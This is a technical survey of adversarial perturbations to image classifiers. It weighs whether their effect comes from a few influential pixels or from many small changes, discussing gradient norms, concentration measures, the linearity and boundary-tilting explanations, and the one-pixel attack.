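# Whether adversarial perturbations come from a few influential pixels or from small changes spread across many pixels

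## Perturbations, input gradients and what "a few pixels" means

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, small by some stated measure, that an attacker chooses to make a classifier err. Most research on these perturbations concerns images. A neural network that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after a change too faint for a person to notice. It may also mislabel the photograph after a change to a handful of pixels, even though a person can see the change and still tell what the picture shows. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described the problem in image classifiers, and a large literature on attacks and defences followed.

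The two kinds of change suggest two possible sources of the weakness. It might be spread over the whole image, so that an attack works by adding up thousands of tiny effects, or it might lie in a few influential pixels, with the rest of the image hardly mattering. Which is right depends on the definitions of "small", "influential" and "a few", each of which has several technical meanings.

### Images, scores and slopes

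A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a grey image of height h and width w as a vector of hw intensities, each between 0 and 1, and a colour image as a vector of 3hw. Each entry is called a coordinate, which in a colour image is one colour channel of one pixel, and d is the number of coordinates. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour images in ten classes, uses 32×32 images, which have 1,024 pixels and d = 3,072. Networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, commonly take 224×224 images, which have 50,176 pixels and d = 150,528.

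From this vector x the network computes one score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), over all classes j other than y.

The classifier errs when the margin is negative. Attackers also use the loss, the quantity that training is meant to lower. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

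The input gradient, g, lists the slope of the loss (or of the margin) with respect to each coordinate of the image. Entry g_i is the rate at which the loss rises as coordinate i rises and the others stay fixed. Whether a study differentiates the loss or the margin often makes little difference. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the gradient of the cross-entropy is a sum, over the wrong classes, of the gradients of the score gaps, with each class weighted by its probability. If one wrong class has nearly all of the remaining probability, the loss gradient is essentially the margin gradient multiplied by a negative number, so the two have the same shape. Their shapes can differ when several wrong classes have substantial probability.

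### Four sizes of a change

Researchers measure a change to an image in four main ways:

- ℓ0 is the number of coordinates that differ.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary Euclidean length.
- ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate.

Two changes to an image with only three coordinates show how far these can disagree.

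| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0.2, −0.2, 0.2) | 3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

By ℓ0 the top row is the smaller change. By ℓ2 and ℓ∞ it is the larger one, and ℓ1 cannot tell them apart.

A dense perturbation may change every coordinate, but each by at most a small amount ε (an ℓ∞ limit). A sparse perturbation may change at most k pixels, each to any valid value (an ℓ0 limit). The size of a sparse perturbation is normally the number of pixels changed, not the number of coordinates. Carlini and Wagner treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes, because they argue that a limit on single colour planes would not be meaningful. If the three coordinates in the table are the red, green and blue values of one pixel, both rows are one-pixel changes.

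"A few" has no fixed value either. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of k-pixel attacks, uses k = 20 in a worked example with 1,024 pixels, or about 2% of the image. On ImageNet, it reports results at k = 50, or 0.1% of the image.

A small change to every pixel can be as large in Euclidean (ℓ2) length as a drastic change to one pixel. Moving every coordinate of a 32×32 colour image by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ limit, produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, compared with 1.73 for turning one black pixel white.

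### What the gradient predicts

Suppose that the loss near x is a flat slope with no curvature. A change δ then raises the loss by

g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_dδ_d.

This is the first-order prediction. The attacker's problem is to make the sum as large as the limit on δ allows.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each coordinate can change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. To raise the loss most, each coordinate i moves by the full ε, up if g_i is positive and down if it is negative. Each move contributes ε|g_i|, so the total rise is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, the sum of its absolute slopes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient. The result is exact for a linear classifier because there is no curvature to ignore. *Robust Adversarial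 Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) derives the bound ε‖w‖₁ for a classifier with weights w and shows that a perturbation of ε times the signs of the weights attains it.

An ℓ2 limit constrains all the coordinates together, so changing one more leaves less room to change the others. The attacker does best by moving each coordinate in proportion to its slope, and the rise is ε‖g‖₂. An ℓ1 limit also constrains the coordinates together, but each unit of change counts equally toward it, whichever coordinate changes. The attacker therefore does best by changing only the steepest coordinate, and the rise is ε times the largest |g_i|.

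These are three cases of one rule. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) shows that, to first order, the worst change of ℓp size ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Here ‖g‖_q is the dual norm of g, the largest value that g_1v_1 + … + g_dv_d can take when v has ℓp size at most 1. So ℓ∞ pairs with ℓ1, ℓ2 with itself, and ℓ1 with ℓ∞. With a gradient of (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the predicted rise is 0.45 under the ℓ∞ limit, 0.32 under ℓ2 and 0.30 under ℓ1.

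The ℓ∞ case is powerful because the contributions from different coordinates all have the same sign. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the effects of random noise on different coordinates would tend to cancel, but an attacker who knows the gradient can make them add up. The sum also has more terms in a larger image, which is one reason to expect image size to matter.

ℓ0 is not a norm in the strict sense and has no dual, but the sparse case is easy to work out directly. If the attacker may move only k coordinates, each by at most ε, the predicted rise is ε times the sum of the k largest absolute slopes. A dense attack collects the whole ℓ1 norm, and a k-coordinate attack at the same ε collects only the top of the list.

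Real sparse attacks can move a pixel as far as the valid range permits, so the predicted gain from a coordinate is its slope multiplied by the room left in the useful direction. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* scores each pixel by adding up the best predicted gains over its three colour channels. Even ignoring curvature, the pixels with the steepest slopes are therefore not always the best ones for a sparse attack. If the loss rises as a pixel gets brighter and the pixel is already nearly white, brightening it further gains almost nothing.

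Curvature makes the gradient's prediction less reliable for sparse attacks than for dense ones. For a dense attack, the predicted gain shrinks in proportion to ε while the error from curvature shrinks roughly with ε², so the prediction is usually good at small ε. A full-range change to one pixel is not small, so the error can be large relative to the predicted gain. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves that the true change in the margin can differ from the predicted one by up to λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ bounds how fast the pixel's slopes change as the pixel moves. If the predicted gain is smaller than that, the gradient alone does not guarantee that changing the pixel helps the attacker. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) notes that adversarial images may lie near an image even when its gradient is small,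 because of errors in the first-order approximation.

### Measuring concentration

How much weaker a k-coordinate attack is than a dense one depends on how concentrated the gradient is, meaning how much of its total size lies in a small share of its coordinates.

Counting the non-zero slopes is no use here, because almost every slope in a trained network is at least slightly non-zero, so the count is near d whatever the shape. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, reject the plain count for noisy data because it treats an infinitesimal value like a large one. Counting only the slopes above a threshold helps, but the result then depends on the threshold and on the overall scale of the gradient. Halving every slope puts more of them below the threshold, although the shape has not changed. This matters when comparing models whose gradients differ in size. Lunk, Garreau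 and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, report both a thresholded count and a measure that does not depend on scale, which is safer for questions of shape.

Four scale-free measures recur in this literature.

The **top 1% share** is the sum of the absolute slopes over the steepest 1% of coordinates, divided by the sum over all coordinates. It is the fraction of the dense attack's predicted gain that an attacker would keep by changing only those coordinates at the same ε.

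The **effective number of coordinates** of a gradient g is ‖g‖₁² / ‖g‖₂². It equals 1 if only one coordinate is nonzero and d if all d coordinates are equal in size. *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (Lopes, 2015) shows that it belongs to a family of entropy-based measures, and that a vector with k large entries and many small ones gets a value near k. If an attacker moves every coordinate by ε, the effect on the loss is ε‖g‖₁ with the right signs and typically ε‖g‖₂ with random signs. The ratio of the first effect to the second is the square root of the effective number.

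**Hoyer sparsity.** Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, rescales the same ratio of norms to run from 0, when all entries are equal in size, to 1, when only one is non-zero:

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1).

For slopes that average about zero, **kurtosis** is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean second power. It is high when a few slopes are far larger than the rest.

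These numbers are easier to interpret when compared with those for slopes drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. For Gaussian slopes, the square of the mean absolute value divided by the mean square is 2/π, so the effective number is about 0.64d. The steepest 1% are those more than t = 2.576 standard deviations from zero, and they account for e^(−t²/2), or 3.6%, of the total. For Laplace slopes, the absolute values follow an exponential distribution, so the effective number is 0.5d. The steepest fraction p accounts for p(1 − ln p) of the total, which is 5.6% at p = 0.01. The table adds two extreme shapes and uses d = 3,072 for the last three columns.

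| Shape of the gradient | Top 1% share | Effective number | At d = 3,072 | Hoyer sparsity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All slopes equal in size | 1% | d | 3,072 | 0 | 1 |
| Gaussian | 3.6% | 0.64d | 1,956 | 0.21 | 3 |
| Laplace | 5.6% | 0.5d | 1,536 | 0.30 | 6 |
| 1% equal in size, the rest zero | 100% | 0.01d | 31 | 0.92 | 100 |

In the Laplace row, 94% of the total lies outside the top 1%, even though the distribution is heavy-tailed and a map of such a gradient would show obvious bright spots. Bright spots on a gradient map are therefore weak evidence that a few pixels hold most of the sensitivity.

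Concentration nonetheless reduces the number of coordinates a sparse attack must change. Suppose each coordinate of a 32×32 colour image can move by at most half the pixel range. To match the predicted gain of a dense attack at 8/255, an attacker must move 193 coordinates by that amount if the slopes are equal, 57 if they are Gaussian and 35 if they are Laplace.

Published figures can be hard to compare because the measures react to different things and their definitions vary. Kurtosis is very sensitive to single spikes. Replacing one of 3,072 Gaussian slopes with a slope of twenty standard deviations raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 43, but lowers the effective number only from 1,956 to about 1,760. Hurley and Rickard list a version of kurtosis without the factor for the number of entries, so its values shrink as images grow. Some studies take the kurtosis of absolute values instead of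 signed slopes, which raises the reference value from 3 to 3.9 for Gaussian slopes and from 6 to 9 for Laplace ones. *The Effective Number of Nonzeros* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its effective number on a different entropy that gives small entries more weight. The result is about 0.75d for Gaussian entries and 0.66d for Laplace ones.

Concentration figures for pixels and for coordinates are not directly comparable, because averaging across colour channels can smooth a gradient. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) scores each pixel by averaging the absolute slopes of its colour channels, then caps the highest scores to limit the influence of isolated spikes. Even without the cap, if the three slopes in each pixel are independent Laplace draws, averaging raises the effective number from half of the coordinates to three quarters of the pixels. If the three slopes are always equal in size,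 the effective number is still half of the pixels.

### Three meanings of "come from"

Whether perturbations "come from" a few pixels can be a question about which pixels an attack changes, which pixels would be enough for the attack to succeed, or which pixels account for most of the model's sensitivity.

Which pixels an attack changes depends mostly on the attack's rules. The fast gradient sign method changes every coordinate with a non-zero gradient by the same ε, so the perturbation doesn't show where the gradient is large. A k-pixel attack is limited to changing at most k pixels. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, found evidence that the pattern of changes can be misleading about which regions matter. They divided images into a grid, reran attacks with different sets of regions open to change, and recorded how large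 a perturbation each attack needed. They then calculated how much each region helped reduce that size, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. Perturbations made under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits looked very different, but the regions that mattered were similar.

If changing some set of k pixels can flip the model's answer, then k pixels are enough. This doesn't make those pixels special, since many other sets might work too.

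The measures of concentration show which pixels hold most of the sensitivity according to the gradient, but the gradient only describes the effect of very small changes around one image. A pixel with a large gradient may already be at the limit of its allowed range, or its gradient may shrink as soon as its value changes. Changing a pixel's value completely may also affect the output considerably, even if its gradient is almost zero.

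A linear classifier can be vulnerable to both dense and sparse attacks even when it is equally sensitive to every pixel. Suppose the image is uniformly mid-grey with 3,072 coordinates, the margin is 1, and every coordinate has a slope of size 0.02. A dense attack changes every pixel and succeeds once ε passes 0.0163, a little over 4/255. A sparse attack can lower the margin by 0.03 with each pixel that it pushes to the end of its range, so any 34 pixels, about 3% of the image, are enough. It would be wrong to conclude from the sparse attack that the weakness lies in a few particular pixels, or from the even gradient that no small set of pixels could be dangerous.

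The rest of this report therefore treats the three questions separately. A successful k-pixel attack is evidence about which pixels are enough to change the model's prediction, and a measured gradient is evidence about which pixels the model's output is most sensitive to.

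## The view that many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the classic statement of the view that the weakness is spread over the whole image. They argued that networks respond too linearly to small changes, and that an image has so many coordinates that thousands of tiny responses can add up to a large one. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested almost the reverse, that networks are vulnerable because they are highly non-linear, with adversarial images scattered in rare pockets through the space of possible images.

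### The linear argument

Most image formats store each colour value in 8 bits and drop any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. If every colour value changes by less than that, the change is too small for the format to record, so a classifier should give the same answer. This is why the argument uses an ℓ∞ limit, ε, on the change to each value.

Suppose the classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the sum by w·η, whatever the image shows. If each coordinate can change by at most ε, the best attack changes every coordinate by ε, matching the signs of the weights. This raises the sum by εmd, where m is the average size of the weights and d is the number of coordinates. Since ε doesn't depend on d, doubling the number of coordinates while m stays fixed doubles the effect without a larger change to any coordinate. Goodfellow and colleagues describe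 this as "accidental steganography," in which the model responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even when other signals are far stronger.

Extending this argument from linear models to neural networks requires the hypothesis that networks behave almost linearly near an image. Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Designers favour these units because near-linear behaviour makes training easier. If networks are linear enough, a perturbation computed from a single gradient should fool them.

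On MNIST, a collection of 28×28 handwritten digits, the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25 gave a linear softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of such images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. As ε grew along the attack direction for one digit, the ten class scores moved in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers covered a long, unbroken range of ε, not isolated pockets.

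If neural networks resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce, different models should make the same mistakes. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that when a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an image made to fool the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near particular points. The RBF network also misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial images made against it, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%.

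A classifier should ignore changes smaller than the precision of the stored image, but these experiments use larger ones. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a change of 0.25 on MNIST, about 64 grey levels, and justifies it by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white and stay readable. The common limit of 8/255 is eight times the stored precision. The premise about precision establishes that a classifier should ignore some changes, but it doesn't fix how large they may be. Small changes across many pixels can add up at any ε, the maximum change per pixel, for which the classifier's response is close to linear.

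### Why the total grows with √d

The argument is weak because it assumes that the typical weight size m stays fixed as images grow. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that typical weights shrink when a unit has more inputs. Engineers usually draw initial weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs d, which keeps signals from growing or shrinking too much from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size proportional to 1/√d, so the total εmd grows as √d instead of d.

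Small changes can add up even in a single neuron connected to all d input coordinates. If its weights are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/d, their average absolute value is √(2/π)/√d, or about 0.80/√d. Changing each coordinate by ε, with the same sign as its weight, therefore moves the output by about 0.80ε√d. If the signs are random instead, the output typically moves by ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which is about ε because that length is close to 1 at any d.

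| Image | d | Aligned signs, ε = 8/255 | Random signs, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 9.7 | 0.03 |

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the neuron's ordinary output is typically below 1, so the aligned change outweighs the picture's own contribution even in the small image. The larger image has 49 times as many coordinates, and the total effect is seven times as large. But each coordinate contributes less, about 0.00006 compared with 0.00045 in the small image.

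Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same scaling holds for untrained deep ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional. The ℓq norm of the loss gradient grows in proportion to d^(1/q − 1/2). The next table gives the results for three kinds of limit. Its last column multiplies the budget by d^(1/p) for an ℓp limit, which keeps the typical change per coordinate the same as the image grows.

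| Limit on the attack | Norm of the gradient that matters | Effect at a fixed budget | Effect at a fixed change per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | grows as √d | grows as √d |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | constant | grows as √d |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | shrinks as 1/√d | grows as √d |

The last entry in the ℓ1 row cannot describe a real attack. The best ℓ1 attack puts its whole budget on one coordinate. At 8/255 per coordinate, the budget for a 32×32 colour image is 96, but a coordinate can change by at most 1. To first order, then, larger images help an attacker who changes every coordinate and hinder one who must rely on a single coordinate.

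The proof writes the slope of a class score with respect to one coordinate as a sum over all paths through the network from that coordinate to the score. Each active path contributes the product of its weights. Because the weights are uncorrelated and average zero, the cross terms between different paths average zero when the sum is squared. The mean squared slope is therefore the number of paths times the average squared contribution of each. The initial weight variance exactly offsets the number of paths and the half of the units that the ReLUs switch off, so the mean squared slope is 1/d for every coordinate, at any depth or width.

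The evenness in this result comes partly from an assumption. The theorem requires every coordinate to have the same pattern of connections to the output, which is exactly true of fully connected networks and true of convolutional ones except near the edges. The architecture treats all pixels alike, so none is favoured at the start of training. Training could still favour some of them, and checking this requires measuring gradients. The theorem also does not cover residual networks, because their shortcut connections break its condition on the weights.

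Average pooling, which replaces a block of n neighbouring values with their mean, is an exception. Its weights are 1/n, smaller than the 1/√n of random initialisation, so the theory predicts smaller gradients. In tests on CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than networks that shrank the image in other ways, though by less than the theory predicted.

To test whether the √d growth persists after training, the same authors enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. The larger images contained no new information, so any change in vulnerability had to come from the classifiers. They trained one convolutional network for each image size and each strength of adversarial training, all with the same number of parameters. On held-out images, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient rose in proportion to √d, which is eight times larger at 256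 pixels a side than at 32. Vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on unperturbed images stayed the same across sizes. Stronger adversarial training slowed the growth and eventually removed it, at about the strength where accuracy began to fall. In a second experiment, they shrank about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, grouped into 12 merged classes, and found essentially the same dependence on size.

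The attacks in the CIFAR-10 size tests could change each coordinate by only 0.08% of its range, a fifth of one grey level. First-order predictions should work best for changes this small, so the tests are weaker evidence about attacks at 8/255, which are about forty times larger. In another experiment, which used 0.5%, networks trained by several different methods fell on nearly the same curve relating average gradient size to vulnerability, as one would expect if first-order effects cause most of the damage.

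### The evidence from random noise

If many coordinates share the sensitivity, a classifier should withstand random noise much larger than the perturbation that fools it. Suppose noise changes every coordinate by ε, with a random sign for each. If one coordinate held all the sensitivity, it would move in the harmful direction half the time, and the noise would then do as much damage as the best dense attack. With k equally important coordinates, all the signs are harmful in only one in 2^k draws, and a typical draw has 1/√k of the effect it would have if they all were. That is 32% for ten coordinates, 10% for a hundred and 1.8% for 3,072.

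Large random noise mostly fails to change a classifier's answer. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell pairs of classes apart, using CIFAR-10 and two other collections. For each image, they looked for the smallest step along the gradient that flipped the answer, and found one for about 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images in a typical pair. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. With noise up to twice the Euclidean length of the successful attack, 0.17% of the images were misclassified at least once. This rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. For two standard ImageNet networks, noise ten times as long as the attack succeeded at least once on 2.5% and 1.4% of images.

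The failure rates that Sutton and colleagues report don't directly support the spread-out view, because the noise was matched to the attack by Euclidean length and so can't rule out a single dominant pixel. A random change of fixed length in 3,072 dimensions has only about 1/55 of its length along any given direction, including that of a single coordinate. If only one coordinate mattered, noise five times as long as the attack would move it by about 9% of what the attack needs. The simplest mathematical model that Sutton and colleagues analyse is a classifier that depends on one coordinate alone, and random noise almost never flips it. To rule out a single dominant pixel, the noise has to match the attack coordinate by coordinate.

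As a control experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST images with +ε or −ε added at random to every pixel. If one or two pixels had accounted for the network's sensitivity, a large share of these images would have contained the worst possible change, and the noise would have worked as a form of adversarial training. But the noise barely helped, as the network still misclassified 86.2% of sign-gradient images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise and 17.9% after adversarial training. This is good evidence against one or two dominant pixels, though it comes from one kind of network and a very simple dataset.

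The attack sizes that Sutton and colleagues report also support the view that many small changes add up. Their attacks follow the gradient, and the average ℓ1 and ℓ2 lengths on CIFAR-10 imply an effective number of roughly 1,100 coordinates out of 3,072. Sutton and colleagues nevertheless describe the attacks as "very localised", because the largest change to any coordinate far exceeds the average.

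Testing a classifier with random noise can rule out a single dominant coordinate, but it can't easily distinguish several hundred influential coordinates from several thousand. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and the noise has random signs. If 2,000 draws at five times the attack's ε all fail to change the classification, the effective number of coordinates is probably above about 270. If the noise is only as large as the attack, the same result gives a lower bound of only around ten.

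Tests with faint noise also don't measure how a classifier responds to large changes in single pixels. A classifier could pass every such test and still fail when an attacker changes one pixel from black to white.

The 41% figure is also too high to be explained by a flat boundary at the estimated distance. Sutton and colleagues prove that noise of length δ crosses a flat boundary at distance ε with probability at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2). With noise ten times as long as the attack, 2,000 draws would therefore succeed on at most about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000. Either the boundaries bend or the single gradient step overestimated their distance. An overestimate by a factor of two would be enough to explain the figure, since about one draw in 350 would cross a flat boundary at half the distance.

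### Image size and tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the claim that more coordinates mean more vulnerability. They accept that w·η grows with d, but argue that w·x grows too if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, so the perturbation's effect does not grow relative to that of the original signal.

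Their test used a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places a flat boundary as far as it can from both classes. They trained it to separate threes from sevens at 28×28 pixels and again after enlarging the digits to 200×200, with a little noise added to every pixel in both sets. Both versions had an error rate of 2.7%. Making the classifier get 99% of the digits wrong took a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 in the small images and 31 in the large ones. That is about 0.16 of the pixel range per pixel in both cases, although the large images had about fifty times as many pixels.

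Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also enlarged small images and found the opposite. The most likely explanation, which neither paper tests, is that the two kinds of classifier treat redundant pixels differently. When one pixel becomes many identical copies, a classifier can divide the old weight evenly among them, which leaves the ℓ1 norm of the weights and the effect of a dense attack unchanged. But it can also add extra weights that sum to zero over the copies. These have no effect on any enlarged image, because the copies are always identical, but they can affect the output when an attacker makes the copies different.

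Training a support vector machine penalizes long weight vectors, which discourages weight components that the data never use, and the added noise discourages them further. A convolutional network starts with random weights, and ordinary training does little to remove the unused parts. This would also explain why strong adversarial training stopped vulnerability from growing with image size, since its perturbed images do use those parts. On this reading, a larger image allows a classifier to be more vulnerable, but how vulnerable it becomes depends on the training method.

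A second objection is that some linear models aren't vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of 100×100 images. The left half was random noise in both classes, and the right half was black in one and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To move an image to the decision boundary along the gradient, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and a person couldn't classify the resulting image either.

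In this example, the sensitivity is spread evenly over 5,000 pixels, yet no faint attack exists. The difference between the classes is spread over the same pixels, so the margin is as large as the sum of the slopes would suggest. A spread gradient makes a dense attack efficient, but the attack is faint only when the margin is small compared with the gradient's ℓ1 norm.

Tanay and Griffin propose *boundary tilting* instead of the linear explanation. Real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. A boundary can separate the classes correctly within that part but be tilted so that, just outside it, the boundary passes close to the data. Tilting has little effect on accuracy if it happens along a direction in which the data hardly vary. In one example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right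 angle along the second direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data, but brings the boundary far closer to nearly all of them. In their experiments with support vector machines, weak regularisation (a weak penalty on large weights) let the classifier overfit in this way, while strong regularisation moved the boundary back towards the one halfway between the class averages.

Boundary tilting can involve one pixel or many. A direction of low variance could be a single pixel, such as a corner that is black in every MNIST digit, and a large weight there would cause no errors until someone changed that pixel. It could also be a fine pattern across the whole picture. The extra weights on copied pixels are a tilt of this second kind, so the √d result is compatible with boundary tilting. The remaining disagreement is over whether linearity and a large number of coordinates are enough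 on their own to produce adversarial examples, and the toy example supports Tanay and Griffin's view that they are not.

### Are networks linear enough?

Extending the argument from linear models to networks depends on the gradient at the original image staying informative all the way to the adversarial one. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) checked this directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined together, and their algorithm finds every point where a straight line through image space crosses from one piece to the next. They ran it on lines from test images to the fast-gradient-sign versions of those images.

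The lines crossed many pieces, and more than lines of the same length in random directions did. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, the median ratio was 1.36. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that this alone doesn't refute the linear explanation, because neighbouring pieces might have nearly the same slope. So they compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error of more than 250%. They conclude that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

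An error of that size is less damaging than it sounds, because the rise in the loss depends only on the average slope in the direction of the attack. The gradient can change greatly in other directions without affecting that slope. In the one-neuron example at d = 3,072, the aligned effect was 44 times the typical effect of random signs. If a gradient error 2.5 times as long as the gradient had no systematic relation to the attack's signs, its contributions would mostly cancel, as those of random noise do, and it would typically change the total by about 2.5/44, or 6%.

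However, the error may be related to the attack. If the slope in the attack direction flattens as the image changes, the predicted gain disappears. Comparing whole gradients can't distinguish this case from the harmless one, where the error is unrelated to the attack.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tried to vary linearity itself in a smaller experiment, reported in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST with different penalties on large weights and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. Networks with larger weights were more confident in their wrong answers, but the accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as the attack grew stronger. The experiment provides little evidence about linearity, because shrinking the weights doesn't necessarily make a network less linear. For example, multiplying all the class scores by a positive constant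 changes the network's confidence but none of its decisions.

A more careful defence of the linear view distinguishes three scales. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) takes the distinction from a 2021 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues. Very close to an image, no ReLU switches on or off and the network is exactly linear. Over long distances it is highly non-linear. The *mesoscopic* scale lies between these and is the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Bubeck and colleagues proved that networks with random weights are almost linear at this scale, meaning that as d grows, the change in the gradient becomes negligible compared with the gradient itself. The path from the image to the adversarial example may cross many linear pieces of the network, provided that their slopes are similar.

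Melamed and colleagues extend the result to trained two-layer networks, under restrictive conditions. The training images must lie in a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space, and the network's units must be smooth. The result covers only perturbations at right angles to that subspace. Earlier work had proved that adversarial perturbations exist in those directions, which are also the directions in which a boundary can tilt without reducing accuracy.

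They then measured how much the gradient changed within the usual ℓ∞ limits, 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It hardly changed in random directions but changed more along the gradient, by amounts that varied widely between images. The average change was nearly the same for the two datasets, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many coordinates. They take this as a sign of near-linearity, but their definition requires the change to shrink as the number of coordinates grows, and results from two datasets, each with a different network, are weak evidence of a trend.

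The paper's MALT attack gives more practical evidence. For a linear classifier, the nearest wrong class is the one with the smallest ratio of score gap to the length of the difference between the two classes' gradients. MALT computes this ratio once, at the original image, and attacks the nine most promising classes. On the robust models tested, it succeeded on every image that the standard AutoAttack suite could break and on a few more, and on ImageNet it ran about five times faster. The extra successes lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points, so most of the gain was in speed. Still, the gradients at the original image were a good guide to which boundary an attack could reach.

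All of these measurements come from adversarially trained models. Sotoudeh and Thakur had already found that networks trained for robustness crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces than standard ones, so the two sets of results don't conflict. For standard models, the evidence is mixed. One-step attacks succeed often enough to show that the first gradient is very informative. But Melamed and colleagues note that attacks that recompute the gradient at each step succeed more often, which would not happen if the response were fully linear at that distance.

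## The view that a few pixels are enough

The main evidence that a few pixels are enough comes from attacks that succeed by changing only one, three or five pixels. If adversarial perturbations work by adding up thousands of small effects, changing so few pixels should achieve little. Some proponents of the few-pixel view conclude that adversarial examples can be explained without small effects adding up.

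### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, allowed the attacker to change a single pixel to any colour. A 32×32 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take about 16.8 million colours, which gives about 17 billion possible changes, too many to try one by one. The attack instead used differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidate solutions over many rounds. Each candidate was a list of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The search began with 400 random candidates, and each round combined randomly chosen candidates to make 400 new ones. A new candidate replaced its parent only if it did better, for example by giving a wrong class a higher probability. The search ran for at most 100 rounds and needed the network's output probabilities but no gradients.

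The table shows how often changing one pixel altered the answers of three convolutional networks. The "random search" column gives the results of trying random pixels and colours on the same Kaggle images.

| Network | CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | Random search, Kaggle version | CIFAR-10, original test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
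| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

One-pixel attacks succeeded less often on the original CIFAR-10 test set than on the Kaggle version, which comes from a data science competition and contains images that were blurred, rotated, clipped or sprinkled with bad pixels. On the Kaggle version, Su and colleagues also kept images that the networks misclassified, and treated the network's first answer as the correct one. On the original test set, they attacked only correctly classified images and used a somewhat smaller search. They suggest that success rates were lower there because the networks were more accurate and more confident. The better estimate for ordinary images is therefore that one pixel is enough for about a quarter to a third of them, rather than the two thirds in the paper's headline result.

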